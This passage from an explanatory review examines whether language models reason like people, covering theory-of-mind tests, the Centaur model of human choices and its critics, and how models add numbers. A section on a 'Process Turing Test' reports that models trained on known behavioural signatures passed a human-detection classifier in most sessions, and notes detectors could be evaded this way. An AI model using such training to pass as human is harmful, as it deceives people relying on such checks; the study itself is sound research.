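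| The cat is on the containers, not in them | Box | Basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | Basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket, 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred products like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it more likely memorised a table than learned to multiply, and nobody should report that it is 99% successful at multiplication.

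Some items are less clear. The story about the phone call still says that John "doesn't know what happened in the room", and a reader could take this to overrule the call. Ullman also first reported that GPT-3.5 wrongly answered another question about the transparent bag, which asked what food Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag. An accidental double space in the prompt had caused the error. Without it, the model preferred the right answer, popcorn, at 58%. This item no longer counts as a failure, but the model's sensitivity to a double space shows that it does not read the story as a person would.

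Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, expanded Ullman's examples into a 183-question test, including some questions about bags with correct labels. They ran 15 models on this and other social reasoning tests and concluded that the models relied on shallow rules of thumb. On questions about transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right 18.8% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

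### The same answer or the same computation

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about whether these results show theory of mind because they are asking different questions. Suppose a person sees an action $A$ and uses a computation $f$ to infer that the actor is in mental state $M$, while a model given the same action uses $f'$ to infer $M'$. Researchers who report success mostly ask whether $M = M'$, which is output matching. Those who report failure mostly ask whether $f = f'$, which is process matching, so both groups can be right about the same model.

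Psychologists disagree about what $f$ is in people. In one account, people have a rough theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and they run it backwards:

$$P(\text{mental state} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{mental state}) \times P(\text{mental state})$$

On one account, people understand each other using a theory of how beliefs lead to actions. If John walks straight to the basket, an observer infers what he believes by comparing how likely he would be to do that if he thought the cat was there and if he thought it was in the box. The same theory lets the observer predict where Sally will look from what she believes. Other accounts hold that people imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states directly from visible cues. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore separate the claim that a model computes as people do from the stronger claim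 that both use such a theory.

They illustrate the gap between answers and computations with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. Touching one's own forehead counts as evidence of recognising oneself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot passes. Kosinski had argued that if models pass theory-of-mind tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. The parallel choice is plainly false for the robot. It doesn't recognise itself, yet the test may still be valid for children, because there is little reason to think that any child passes it by following the engineer's rule.

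Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), replying to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach researchers take with animals. Those researchers build a case gradually from experiments that rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations.

### What a failure on an altered story shows

Hu, Sosa and Ullman's diagnosis explains why the two sides talked past each other, but it slightly misdescribes the negative evidence. When GPT-3.5 answers "chocolate" and people answer "popcorn", $M$ and $M'$ differ. Both Ullman and Shapira's team were also comparing outputs, but over a wider range of stories, so part of the dispute is about how many stories a match has to cover.

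Outputs can still count against a shared process. If $f$ and $f'$ were the same, people and models would agree on every story, so one reliable disagreement is enough to show that the computations differ somewhere. But $f$ covers everything between reading the story and answering, including knowing what plastic is. It helps to split it into two steps:

$$f(\text{story}) = b\big(s(\text{story})\big)$$

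Here $s$ is the step that infers what the character has seen and heard, and $b$ is the step that infers her beliefs from that. A model with a perfectly humanlike $b$ could still fail the test because of an error in $s$, as a child who doesn't know the word "transparent" might.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which models fail. In the stories with transparent containers, they spelled out one inference at a time and asked each question 20 times.

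| Added to the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 18% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, then looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference. GPT-4 had difficulty inferring from a container's transparency that a person knows what it contains, but once the story supplied that link, the model nearly always drew the right conclusion. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but less than people do. They concede that the word "recognises" may be a strong hint. One could test this by writing instead that she recognises the handwriting on the label, which should not help a model that is following the story.

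Wrong answers are better evidence about a model's process when a particular rule would produce them. The rule "people believe labels" predicts all four errors about the popcorn, and "people look where the thing was first" predicts all four about the cat. A failure to understand plastic would explain the error about the transparent bag, but not the answer that Sam believes a label she wrote herself. GPT-3.5 also gave its wrong answers very high probability, whereas a model without such a rule would more likely have divided the probability between the options. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-3.5 relied on something like these rules, though not on them alone. When Ullman asked where Mark would look for the cat, instead of where he thought it was, the probabilities were nearly even, at 54% for the basket and 43% for the box. The evidence also doesn't extend to GPT-4, which stopped following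 the label when the story gave it a clear enough reason.

To tell whether a failure separates models from people, we also need to know how people do on the same items. Ullman assumed that anyone with theory of mind could handle the changes. Strachan and colleagues checked by giving altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out that the models still did worse than people overall. But when people also fail a story, a model's failure on it is closer to a match than a mismatch. The multiplication example has the same weakness, because many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

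The wording of a test may mislead both people and models. In one of Shapira's stories, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video. The new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and according to the answer key, she believes him. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that "confusingly" suggests somebody in the story is about to be confused.

People's mistakes on the ordinary version of the task can also be compared with a model's. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment by Birch and Bloom in which adults' own knowledge of where an object was led them to overestimate the chance that a mistaken character would look there. GPT-3.5 makes the opposite error on Ullman's stories, attributing false beliefs to characters who know the truth. The two results come from different stories, so they only hint that people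 and the model err differently. Such a difference might be expected because, as Strachan and colleagues suggest, a model without a viewpoint of its own may have nothing to suppress when it predicts what Sally will do.

### When the worse score hid the better inference

Another test in Strachan and colleagues' study shows how misleading a score can be. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Test-takers must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. On such questions, GPT-4 scored well below people and Llama 2 scored above them.

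GPT-4's wrong answers were almost always that the story didn't give enough information. When the team asked whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. The team then wrote versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, and both people and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. Llama 2 did not distinguish these stories from neutral ones, so its high score on the original test probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

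This is a *counterfactual test*, which changes one thing and checks whether behaviour changes as a proposed explanation predicts. The test reversed the ranking of the two models. It also showed that GPT-4 declined to choose more often than people did on the neutral stories (42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303), a difference that had little to do with inferring what others think.

### Following a belief through a model

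Researchers can also look for $f'$ directly. A model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers held at every word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B handles simple stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model must say what one character believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character could not have known.

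As the model processes the text, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks of the person and container that go with it. When the question is about Carla and her container, the model carries their marks to the end of the text and uses them to retrieve the mark of the drink stored with them, "second drink". Some layers later, it uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee". The team calls each of these retrievals a *lookback*.

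To test this account, the team ran the model on another story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, where the right answer was "tea". They then copied the model's internal state at the last word into its run on the first story. Copying from the late layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by those layers the state contained the word itself. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which was not the answer to either story. That makes sense if the copied state represented "first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the story it was reading.

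When a story states that Bob can see Carla, a further lookback brings information about Carla into the model's answer about Bob. Copying the relevant internal states from such a story into one where Bob can't see her changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The model was therefore using information about who could see whom, at least when the story stated it explicitly.

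Unlike the robot with the red dot, Llama-3 relies on a chain of intermediate steps that keep track of who did what, and changing a step changes its answer in a predictable way. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in a larger Llama model and in Qwen2.5-14B. But they analysed only stories for which the models answered correctly, and in the basic stories nobody moves anything, so the characters lack knowledge but do not hold false beliefs. The researchers also caution against treating the mechanism as conscious reasoning.

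### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested whether any of this machinery is specifically about minds by comparing three kinds of problem, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the picture shows it. The third is a few lines of Python in which a program either copies a list before changing it, so the copy keeps the old value, or gives the list a second name, so the change appears under both names. All three problems involve a record that may be out of date, but only in the first is that record a belief.

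The team replaced the output of one attention head at a time to see which heads affected the answer. In the belief stories, one group of heads responded to whether the record was out of date, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieved the old or new value. Much the same heads played these roles in the code and photograph problems. For the heads that detect an outdated record, the pattern of effects across the model correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, and at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

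Next, they measured how the activity of these heads differed between outdated and current photographs, and added that difference while the model read about Alice. This moved the answer 111% as much as the equivalent difference from belief stories did, and the difference from code moved it 75% as much. Transfer from belief stories to code was weaker, with only 36% of the effect of code's own difference. The three problems therefore share part of a mechanism, but the differences are not interchangeable.

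In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to matching stories about outdated photographs. This is usually read as evidence that people have machinery dedicated to reasoning about minds, although some researchers question how specialised the region is. Sahin and colleagues found no such machinery in the models. This apparent mismatch concerns which parts carry out the reasoning more than what steps they follow, because a dedicated brain region could run the same procedure for beliefs that another region runs for photographs. In Marr's terms, people and models could differ in implementation and still use the same algorithm. Sahin and colleagues also say that belief-specific circuits may exist outside the mechanisms they identified, and that models may handle messier stories differently from the short, regular ones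 in the study.

### Harder stories and live games

A newer model that passes Ullman's original stories gives only weak evidence about how it reasons, because the stories have been public since 2023. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe the risk of "training away", in which a developer keeps correcting a model on the published failures. The model's scores rise but its method stays the same, as when someone adds the answer to 213 × 261 to a memorised multiplication table. Ullman had foreseen this, apologising in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder. Prakash's and Sahin's teams avoided part of the problem by studying models with published weights, which don't change between experiments.

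One remedy is to generate new stories. ExploreToM, a program by Sclar and colleagues (2025), varies who enters, leaves, moves objects and tells others about it, and searches for combinations that models get wrong. Sahin and colleagues report that on these stories GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Because the stories were chosen to be hard and both models date from 2024, the figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. They do show that those models passed the standard task without having a general method for tracking beliefs. By contrast, Street and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 performed as well as adults on stories about what one person thinks another thinks.

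Interactive tests require a model to use its conclusions about other minds rather than state them. In 2023, according to a study that Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track beliefs in social stories but had trouble choosing actions that fitted those beliefs. In Decrypto, a communication game from Lupu and colleagues (2026), players have to consider what both their teammates and their opponents know. Language model agents did worse than people, and worse than simple programs that only compare word meanings. Poor strategy could explain part of that result. But people use their understanding of minds mainly to decide what to say and do, so a model that can predict where Sally will look but does badly in such a game matches only a small part of the human ability.

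## Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices

Most of the models discussed so far learned from general text, so any resemblance to people was a by-product. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained specifically to choose as people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, reported that it predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment they checked. Critics mostly accept that result, but they question whether it shows that Centaur thinks like a person, and whether Centaur can even behave like one without real human choices to guide it.

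### Ten million choices

The team built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other subjects. The team turned each participant's session into text by hand. The text begins with the experiment's instructions and then describes what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

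Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model from Meta. The team left the original parameters unchanged, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained only those. Training made one pass through the collection and adjusted the new parameters only to improve predictions of participants' choices. It took about five days on one processor.

Binz and colleagues measured how well a model predicts people by the average surprisal of people's choices, calculated with natural logarithms instead of in bits, so lower scores are better. A model that assigns every choice a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that assigns every choice 64% scores about 0.44, which was Centaur's average for people whose data it was not trained on.

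| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines to choose from | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For the first row, the team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The other rows cover tests on changed or unfamiliar tasks. Psych-101 contained a game about spaceships but not the version with magic carpets. It contained games with two slot machines or more than three, but none with exactly three. The team had deliberately left out logical reasoning.

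The specialised models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because each used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could read a participant's earlier choices and adjust to that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists typically fit such models to each participant separately. In the slot machine test, the specialised model also used parameters from a different experiment. The comparison with Llama is fairer because Llama read the same histories, and it shows that Centaur's training helped.

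### Simulated players and brain scans

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole sessions, feeding its own choices back to it. One game was the *two-step task*, which psychologists use to distinguish two ways of learning. A player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may give the player treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly over the session.

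Suppose a player picks rocket A, which unexpectedly lands on rocket B's usual planet, and finds treasure there. A player who uses *model-free* learning repeats whatever was rewarded, and so picks rocket A again. A player who uses *model-based* learning considers where the rockets usually go, and so switches to B, which is more likely to reach that planet. The pattern of switching is therefore a process signature. Some people play in one way, some in the other and some in a mixture, and Centaur's simulated players showed the same range. Centaur thus matched the population on a process signature, which is more demanding than matching average scores.

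Another test involved predicting the moves of human players and of an artificial player with similar statistics. People had done well only with the human players. Centaur showed the same pattern, predicting human moves with 64% accuracy and artificial ones with 35%.

The team then used Centaur's internal states to predict brain activity recorded by a scanner while 94 people played the two-step task. Centaur's states predicted it better than Llama's did. The predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press keys. The team suggests that Centaur may do well there because it is good at predicting which key a person will press. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, the advantage over Llama was tiny and only just statistically significant, and not significant at any single layer of the model.

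### What the paper claims

The *Nature* paper calls Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition" and says it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. It does not say that Centaur follows the same steps as a person. It presents the model as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and leaves both the theory and the study of its internal workings to later research. Helmholtz Munich, the lead researchers' institute, goes further in its announcement, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. It says that earlier models could either explain how people think or predict what they do, and that Centaur combines both.

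One part of the paper shows how Centaur can help explain people's choices without providing an explanation itself. In a shopping experiment, people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product good or bad. The team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what participants were doing. In its description, participants picked the product with more good ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties.

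A formula based on this rule fitted people's choices better than older theories but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better). The team looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed, and found that people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Letting the formula weigh both considerations at once brought its score to 71.7. Centaur showed how predictable people's choices were, and the formula provided an explanation that a psychologist can read.

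### Memory and reaction times

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) praise Psych-101 but make three objections to Centaur. They say its developers did not test it severely enough to show that it reproduces the effects that matter to psychological theory. They also say it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. Finally, they argue that even a model without these faults would not necessarily explain anything, because predicting behavior successfully is not the same as explaining it.

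Science (2025) reported that critics found human limits missing in Centaur, which could recall far too many digits and responded with superhuman reaction times. A person who hears a long string of digits soon loses track, but a language model is designed to have access to every word of its prompt. Centaur's training did not remove that access. It only rewarded Centaur for predicting people's choices in particular experiments, and a model can learn to imitate forgetting in those experiments without having a limited memory.

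The reaction times are weaker evidence because Centaur was trained on people's choices, not on how long they took. Tests like this are still reasonable, since Centaur is claimed to simulate any experiment that can be described in words.

People take longer to decide when they are less sure, a regularity known as Hick's law. Binz and colleagues measured how evenly Centaur spread its probability over the options in each choice and found that this correlated with nearly four million human response times. It accounted for more of the variation in those times than the same measure from Llama or the specialised models did.

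*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) disputes what this adds, noting that the measure comes entirely from Centaur's choice probabilities. A model that predicts choices well should also predict which choices are difficult, and response times then follow from Hick's law. The result is still informative about people, since it shows that they respond more slowly when Centaur's predicted probabilities are more evenly spread across the options. But it doesn't show how long Centaur takes to decide or what it does in that time.

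### Taking away the task

If Centaur predicts people's choices by inferring what the task requires, its predictions should get much worse when it has no information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. In one, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in two gardens. They see how leafy and branchy a tree is, press one key to plant it or another to reject it, and find out how many points they won or missed.

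Liu and Ding changed the text that Centaur received in three ways. In one version, they removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened. In another, they replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. In the third, they removed everything except the participant's string of key presses.

| Text given to Centaur | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
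|---|---|
| No instructions | 4 of 4 |
| An order always to output J | 4 of 4 |
| Key presses only | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. But Centaur predicted people's choices significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information they removed.

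The order to output J is the least convincing of the three tests. The order named the letter J, and the score measured agreement with what people had done, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes an instruction to choose option A and says that Centaur kept picking the correct answers. Centaur's training taught it to predict participants' choices, not to obey instructions. The text showed a participant who had been told to press J but often pressed something else, so anyone predicting that participant's next choice would expect this to continue. The test without instructions has a similar weakness, because the record of trees, key presses and points makes much of the task clear.

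The result with key presses alone is harder to dismiss. On two tasks, Centaur needed only a person's earlier choices to beat models that were given what the person was looking at and what they had won. This is possible because people's choices follow patterns over time. If someone repeats their previous choice 90% of the time, a rule that predicts a repeat with 90% probability scores 0.33 on the fit measure, which is better than Centaur's overall average, without using any information about the task.

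Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested separately how Centaur's predictions depend on the task description and on the history of choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when the text described no task. On other tasks, without the choice history, it did worse than the specialised models. Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices.

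The *Nature* paper's supplementary data support the same conclusion. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and more money later, Centaur predicted each choice without seeing the others. It then only equalled the specialised models that psychologists had designed for these tasks. Centaur has still learned something about the tasks, since it equalled those models, but its lead over them in these experiments came from having the same person's earlier choices as input.

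Predicting that people will repeat their earlier choices is legitimate, since real habits are part of human psychology. But this habit is common to many tasks, and we learn little from it about how people handle any one of them. A model could therefore achieve a good average over 160 experiments largely by predicting this one habit.

Live Science asked the researchers who built Centaur about Liu and Ding's results and received no response before publication. It also quotes Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who worked on neither study. Burr says that results from four tasks do not refute the wider project but are enough "to shift the burden of proof" to its supporters.

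### Predicting a choice and playing a whole game

Namazova and colleagues raise a different problem, which doesn't depend on how Centaur works inside. Binz and colleagues had suggested using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, which requires it to produce a realistic session from start to finish. Namazova and colleagues compare this use to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Similarly, a simulator of people would be just as useful without any human mechanism, as long as its behaviour was right.

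Predicting a person's next choice is easier than playing a whole game as a person would. Suppose a game has two slot machines, and the left one pays out more often for the first 50 rounds and the right one for the next 50. A player picks the left machine until round 55, notices the change and picks the right one from then on. The rule "the player will do the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, and misses only the switch, which is the choice the game was designed to study. A model that played the game by repeating its last choice would pick the same machine for all 100 rounds.

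In general, the probability of a whole sequence of choices $a_1$ to $a_T$ is a product of predictions:

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

A model that gave the right probability after every possible history would therefore also produce realistic sessions. But the fit measure averages only over the histories that people produced, where a rare event such as the switch has little weight. When the model plays by itself, one odd choice creates a history that no person would have produced, and its next predictions may be worse.

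Namazova and colleagues ran this game with payout rates of 80% and 20%. Their comparison data came from a simple computer learner, not from people. The learner keeps an estimate of each machine's value and moves it halfway towards each new result. It switches machines soon after the payouts change. Experiments have found that people and animals also switch within several rounds.

Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did. But when the two models played by themselves, Llama switched machines in much the same way as the learner, while Centaur switched only weakly. In some sessions, Centaur settled on one machine after the first few rounds and never switched again. In others, it seemed to choose almost at random. If Centaur relies heavily on previous choices, as Xie and Zhu found, that would explain why it got stuck in some sessions, because a model that predicts repetition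 will keep repeating itself when given its own choices as input.

The team found a similar gap between Centaur and people in the *horizon task*. The experimenter dictates a player's first four choices between two slot machines, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. Trying the less familiar machine makes more sense with six choices left, because the player can use what they learn, and people do try it more often then. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own play didn't show this effect. Unlike people, it also didn't improve over the six free choices.

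This conflicts with the *Nature* paper, which reports that Centaur explored about as much as people on the same task and won similar amounts (54.12 points on average, against 52.78 for people). Centaur could win similar amounts while playing differently, because an average over a session may not show how choices change from round to round. The disagreement about exploration is harder to reconcile. One team measured exploration by fitting a parameter to whole sessions, and the other by plotting the share of good choices in each round.

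On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model, and also played less well. The specialised model had an advantage, because it had been fitted to other participants in the same experiment. Centaur stuck to old rules after they had changed, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people did. Its requests in the 11–20 money request game varied, but they did not match people's either. Namazova and colleagues thank Marcel Binz, the lead author of the *Nature* paper, for advice on using and evaluating Centaur, but do not report what he thought of their results.

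### The ascription fallacy

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that even a perfect match to human behaviour would not show that Centaur has human mental processes. In what they call the *ascription fallacy*, someone first concludes that a machine works like people because it performs like them, then explains its behaviour with the theory that explains theirs. For example, a psychologist might say that Centaur switches rockets because it is planning ahead, since that is why people switch. The argument is close to Block's, but Da Pelo and colleagues add that Centaur's resemblance to people is unsurprising because its makers trained it to behave like them.

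They support the argument with an experiment on the two-step task. They gave a file describing the game's rewards to five general-purpose models, none trained on Psych-101, and measured how well the models' choices matched 300 human decisions.

| Model | Fit to people's choices (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the file | 0.55 |
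| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the file | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the file | 0.58 |
| Specialised model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, from which Centaur was made | 0.63 |

Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that Centaur's success is neither unique nor enough to show humanlike cognition. They caution that the figures are not strictly comparable. Those for Centaur, Llama 3.1 and the specialised model come from the *Nature* paper, which read probabilities directly from Centaur, whereas Da Pelo's team estimated probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times.

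A bigger problem is that the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which no human player could know. When the researchers removed this information, the fit worsened to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary models can equal Centaur without its training.

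However, the flaw makes the experiment a better illustration of the fallacy, because it shows that a process that is certainly not the human one can score well on this measure. A player who can see where the treasure is does not need to learn from past rewards, which is the process that the two-step task measures. The models still came close to Centaur's score, probably because people who have learned which aliens tend to give treasure often pick one that does.

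The paper also scores Centaur's design against theories of how people play the game. According to these theories, people update their estimates after each reward, use knowledge of where the rockets go, remember their first choice until they see its result, and have limited memory. The team judged that Centaur meets only one of these requirements, remembering its first choice until it sees the result. Its overall "cognitive plausibility" score is 0.42 out of 1, despite a score of 0.96 for matching human performance.

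Two of these judgments are open to question. Da Pelo and colleagues say that Centaur doesn't learn from rewards because its parameters stay fixed during a game. But a language model can also adjust to new information through the internal states it computes as it reads, as Llama-3 did when it tracked who had filled which container. They also say that Centaur has no explicit representation of where the rockets go, but they did not look inside the model for one. The lack of a human memory limit is much better supported, but the other judgments remain assumptions until somebody traces what Centaur does during the game.

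The team also asked general-purpose models to guess the brain activity that would accompany each decision. Correlations between the guesses and real recordings from 14 brain regions reached 0.93. But the models' instructions included an example of typical activity, so they could have scored well by repeating it with small changes. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a warning that high correlations with brain data can be easy to get.

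### A Turing test for process

Two co-authors of the *Nature* paper, Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, later helped to compare Centaur with people by process signatures. Their "Process Turing Test" is the study of 30 short tasks described earlier, for which Rmus and colleagues collected 50 runs from each of three AI agents. Three of its four authors, including Rmus, work for Proof of Human, a company that distinguishes people from machines. They therefore have an interest in finding that process can reveal which are machines, although some of their results go against that interest.

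The study's main measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a classifier ranks a random human run above a random machine run. Suppose the classifier scores runs by how human they look, and three human runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while two machine runs score 0.6 and 0.2. The human run scores higher in five of the six possible human-machine pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. It would be 1 if every human run scored higher than every machine run.

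On the 13 tasks where agents performed like people, the AUC was 0.55 for performance alone and 0.88 for process signatures. On the other 17 tasks, the AUC was 0.80 for performance and 0.87 for signatures. Signatures were therefore about equally informative whether or not the agents performed like people. One task was the website check that asks visitors to click on every picture of a certain object. People and agents did equally well on it but clicked in a different order.

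Centaur can only read text, so the team compared it with the agents on three tasks that are easy to write down. In the information sampling task, players pay to uncover numbers before deciding which of two rows is higher. In the Iowa gambling task, they choose between risky and safer decks of cards. The third is a version of the card-sorting test. For each signature, the researchers took the difference between the model's average and the human average and divided it by the standard deviation:

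$$|d| = \frac{|\text{model average} - \text{human average}|}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

| Model | Information sampling | Iowa gambling | Card sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

If people's values follow a bell curve, a model at a distance of 0.44 behaves on average like someone at the 67th percentile, and one at 1.65 like someone at the 95th. A classifier trained on the three tasks classified 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, compared with fewer than 8% for each of the three agents.

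Centaur played the tasks itself in these sessions, so the result is some evidence against the criticism that it can only predict people's choices. Training on human choices appears to have made its behaviour more humanlike in ways it was not specifically trained for. But the advantage was uneven across tasks. Centaur did worst on card sorting, which Namazova and colleagues had also found difficult for it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was closer to people on that task. Some of the gap on the other tasks may come from the format, since the agents had to play from screenshots.

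### Training on the signatures themselves

Rmus and colleagues used the same three tasks for the training experiment mentioned earlier. They took five models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each on people's individual choices alone and a second copy with the added penalty for unusual signatures:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error in predicting choices} + \lambda \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

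Here $f_k$ is the model's value on signature $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the human average and standard deviation, and the weights $\lambda$ and $w_k$ set how much each part counts. One signature in the gambling task is how often a player picks the same deck twice in a row. Suppose people do this 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the model does it 30% of the time. The model is one standard deviation below the human average, so this signature adds a penalty of 1 before weighting.

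The researchers tested the trained models on the signatures used in training, on other signatures from the same task, and on a different task. The table gives the average distance from people, followed by the share of sessions that the classifier misclassified as human.

| Tested on | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures used in training | 0.40 (42%) | 0.22 (66%) |
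| Other signatures, same task | 0.38 (34%) | 0.36 (39%) |
| A different task | 0.62 (17%) | 0.66 (20%) |

The largest model trained with the penalty passed as human in 90.5% of its sessions when tested on the signatures used in training, so anyone who knows which signatures a detector checks could probably train a model to evade it. On a different task, the model passed in only 18% of sessions, about the same as before this training.

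Rmus and colleagues conclude that matching a known set of signatures doesn't produce humanlike behaviour in general. This is probably because the models had not acquired whatever produces the signatures in people, such as a limited memory or a dislike of losses.

The failure on new tasks is inconclusive evidence for this, because the study also found that signatures from different tasks were only weakly correlated. The tasks may draw on different abilities, in which case even a model that gambled exactly as people do would have learned little about sorting cards. Testing other signatures from the same task avoids this problem. A model that had learned to gamble as people do should also have shown the remaining human signatures of gambling, but the tested model was barely closer to people on those than a model trained only on people's choices.

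## How a model adds two numbers, and how people do

Behavioural tests did not settle whether Centaur, or the models trained on process signatures, work internally as people do. Addition allows a more direct comparison, because several teams have traced how language models add and psychologists have studied for decades how people do it.

### Two paths to 95

Schoolchildren learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, reaches the same answer. They found two paths that operate at the same time. One estimates the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get "near 92". The other finds only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the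 other in 9. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95.

This method needs no carrying. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. Here the candidates are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer to 92. An estimate of 89 would have given 85.

Haiku's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. So the team trained a substitute for parts of the model that is easier to interpret, built from 30 million "features" that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. One feature was active whenever one of the numbers ended in 6 and the other in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table.

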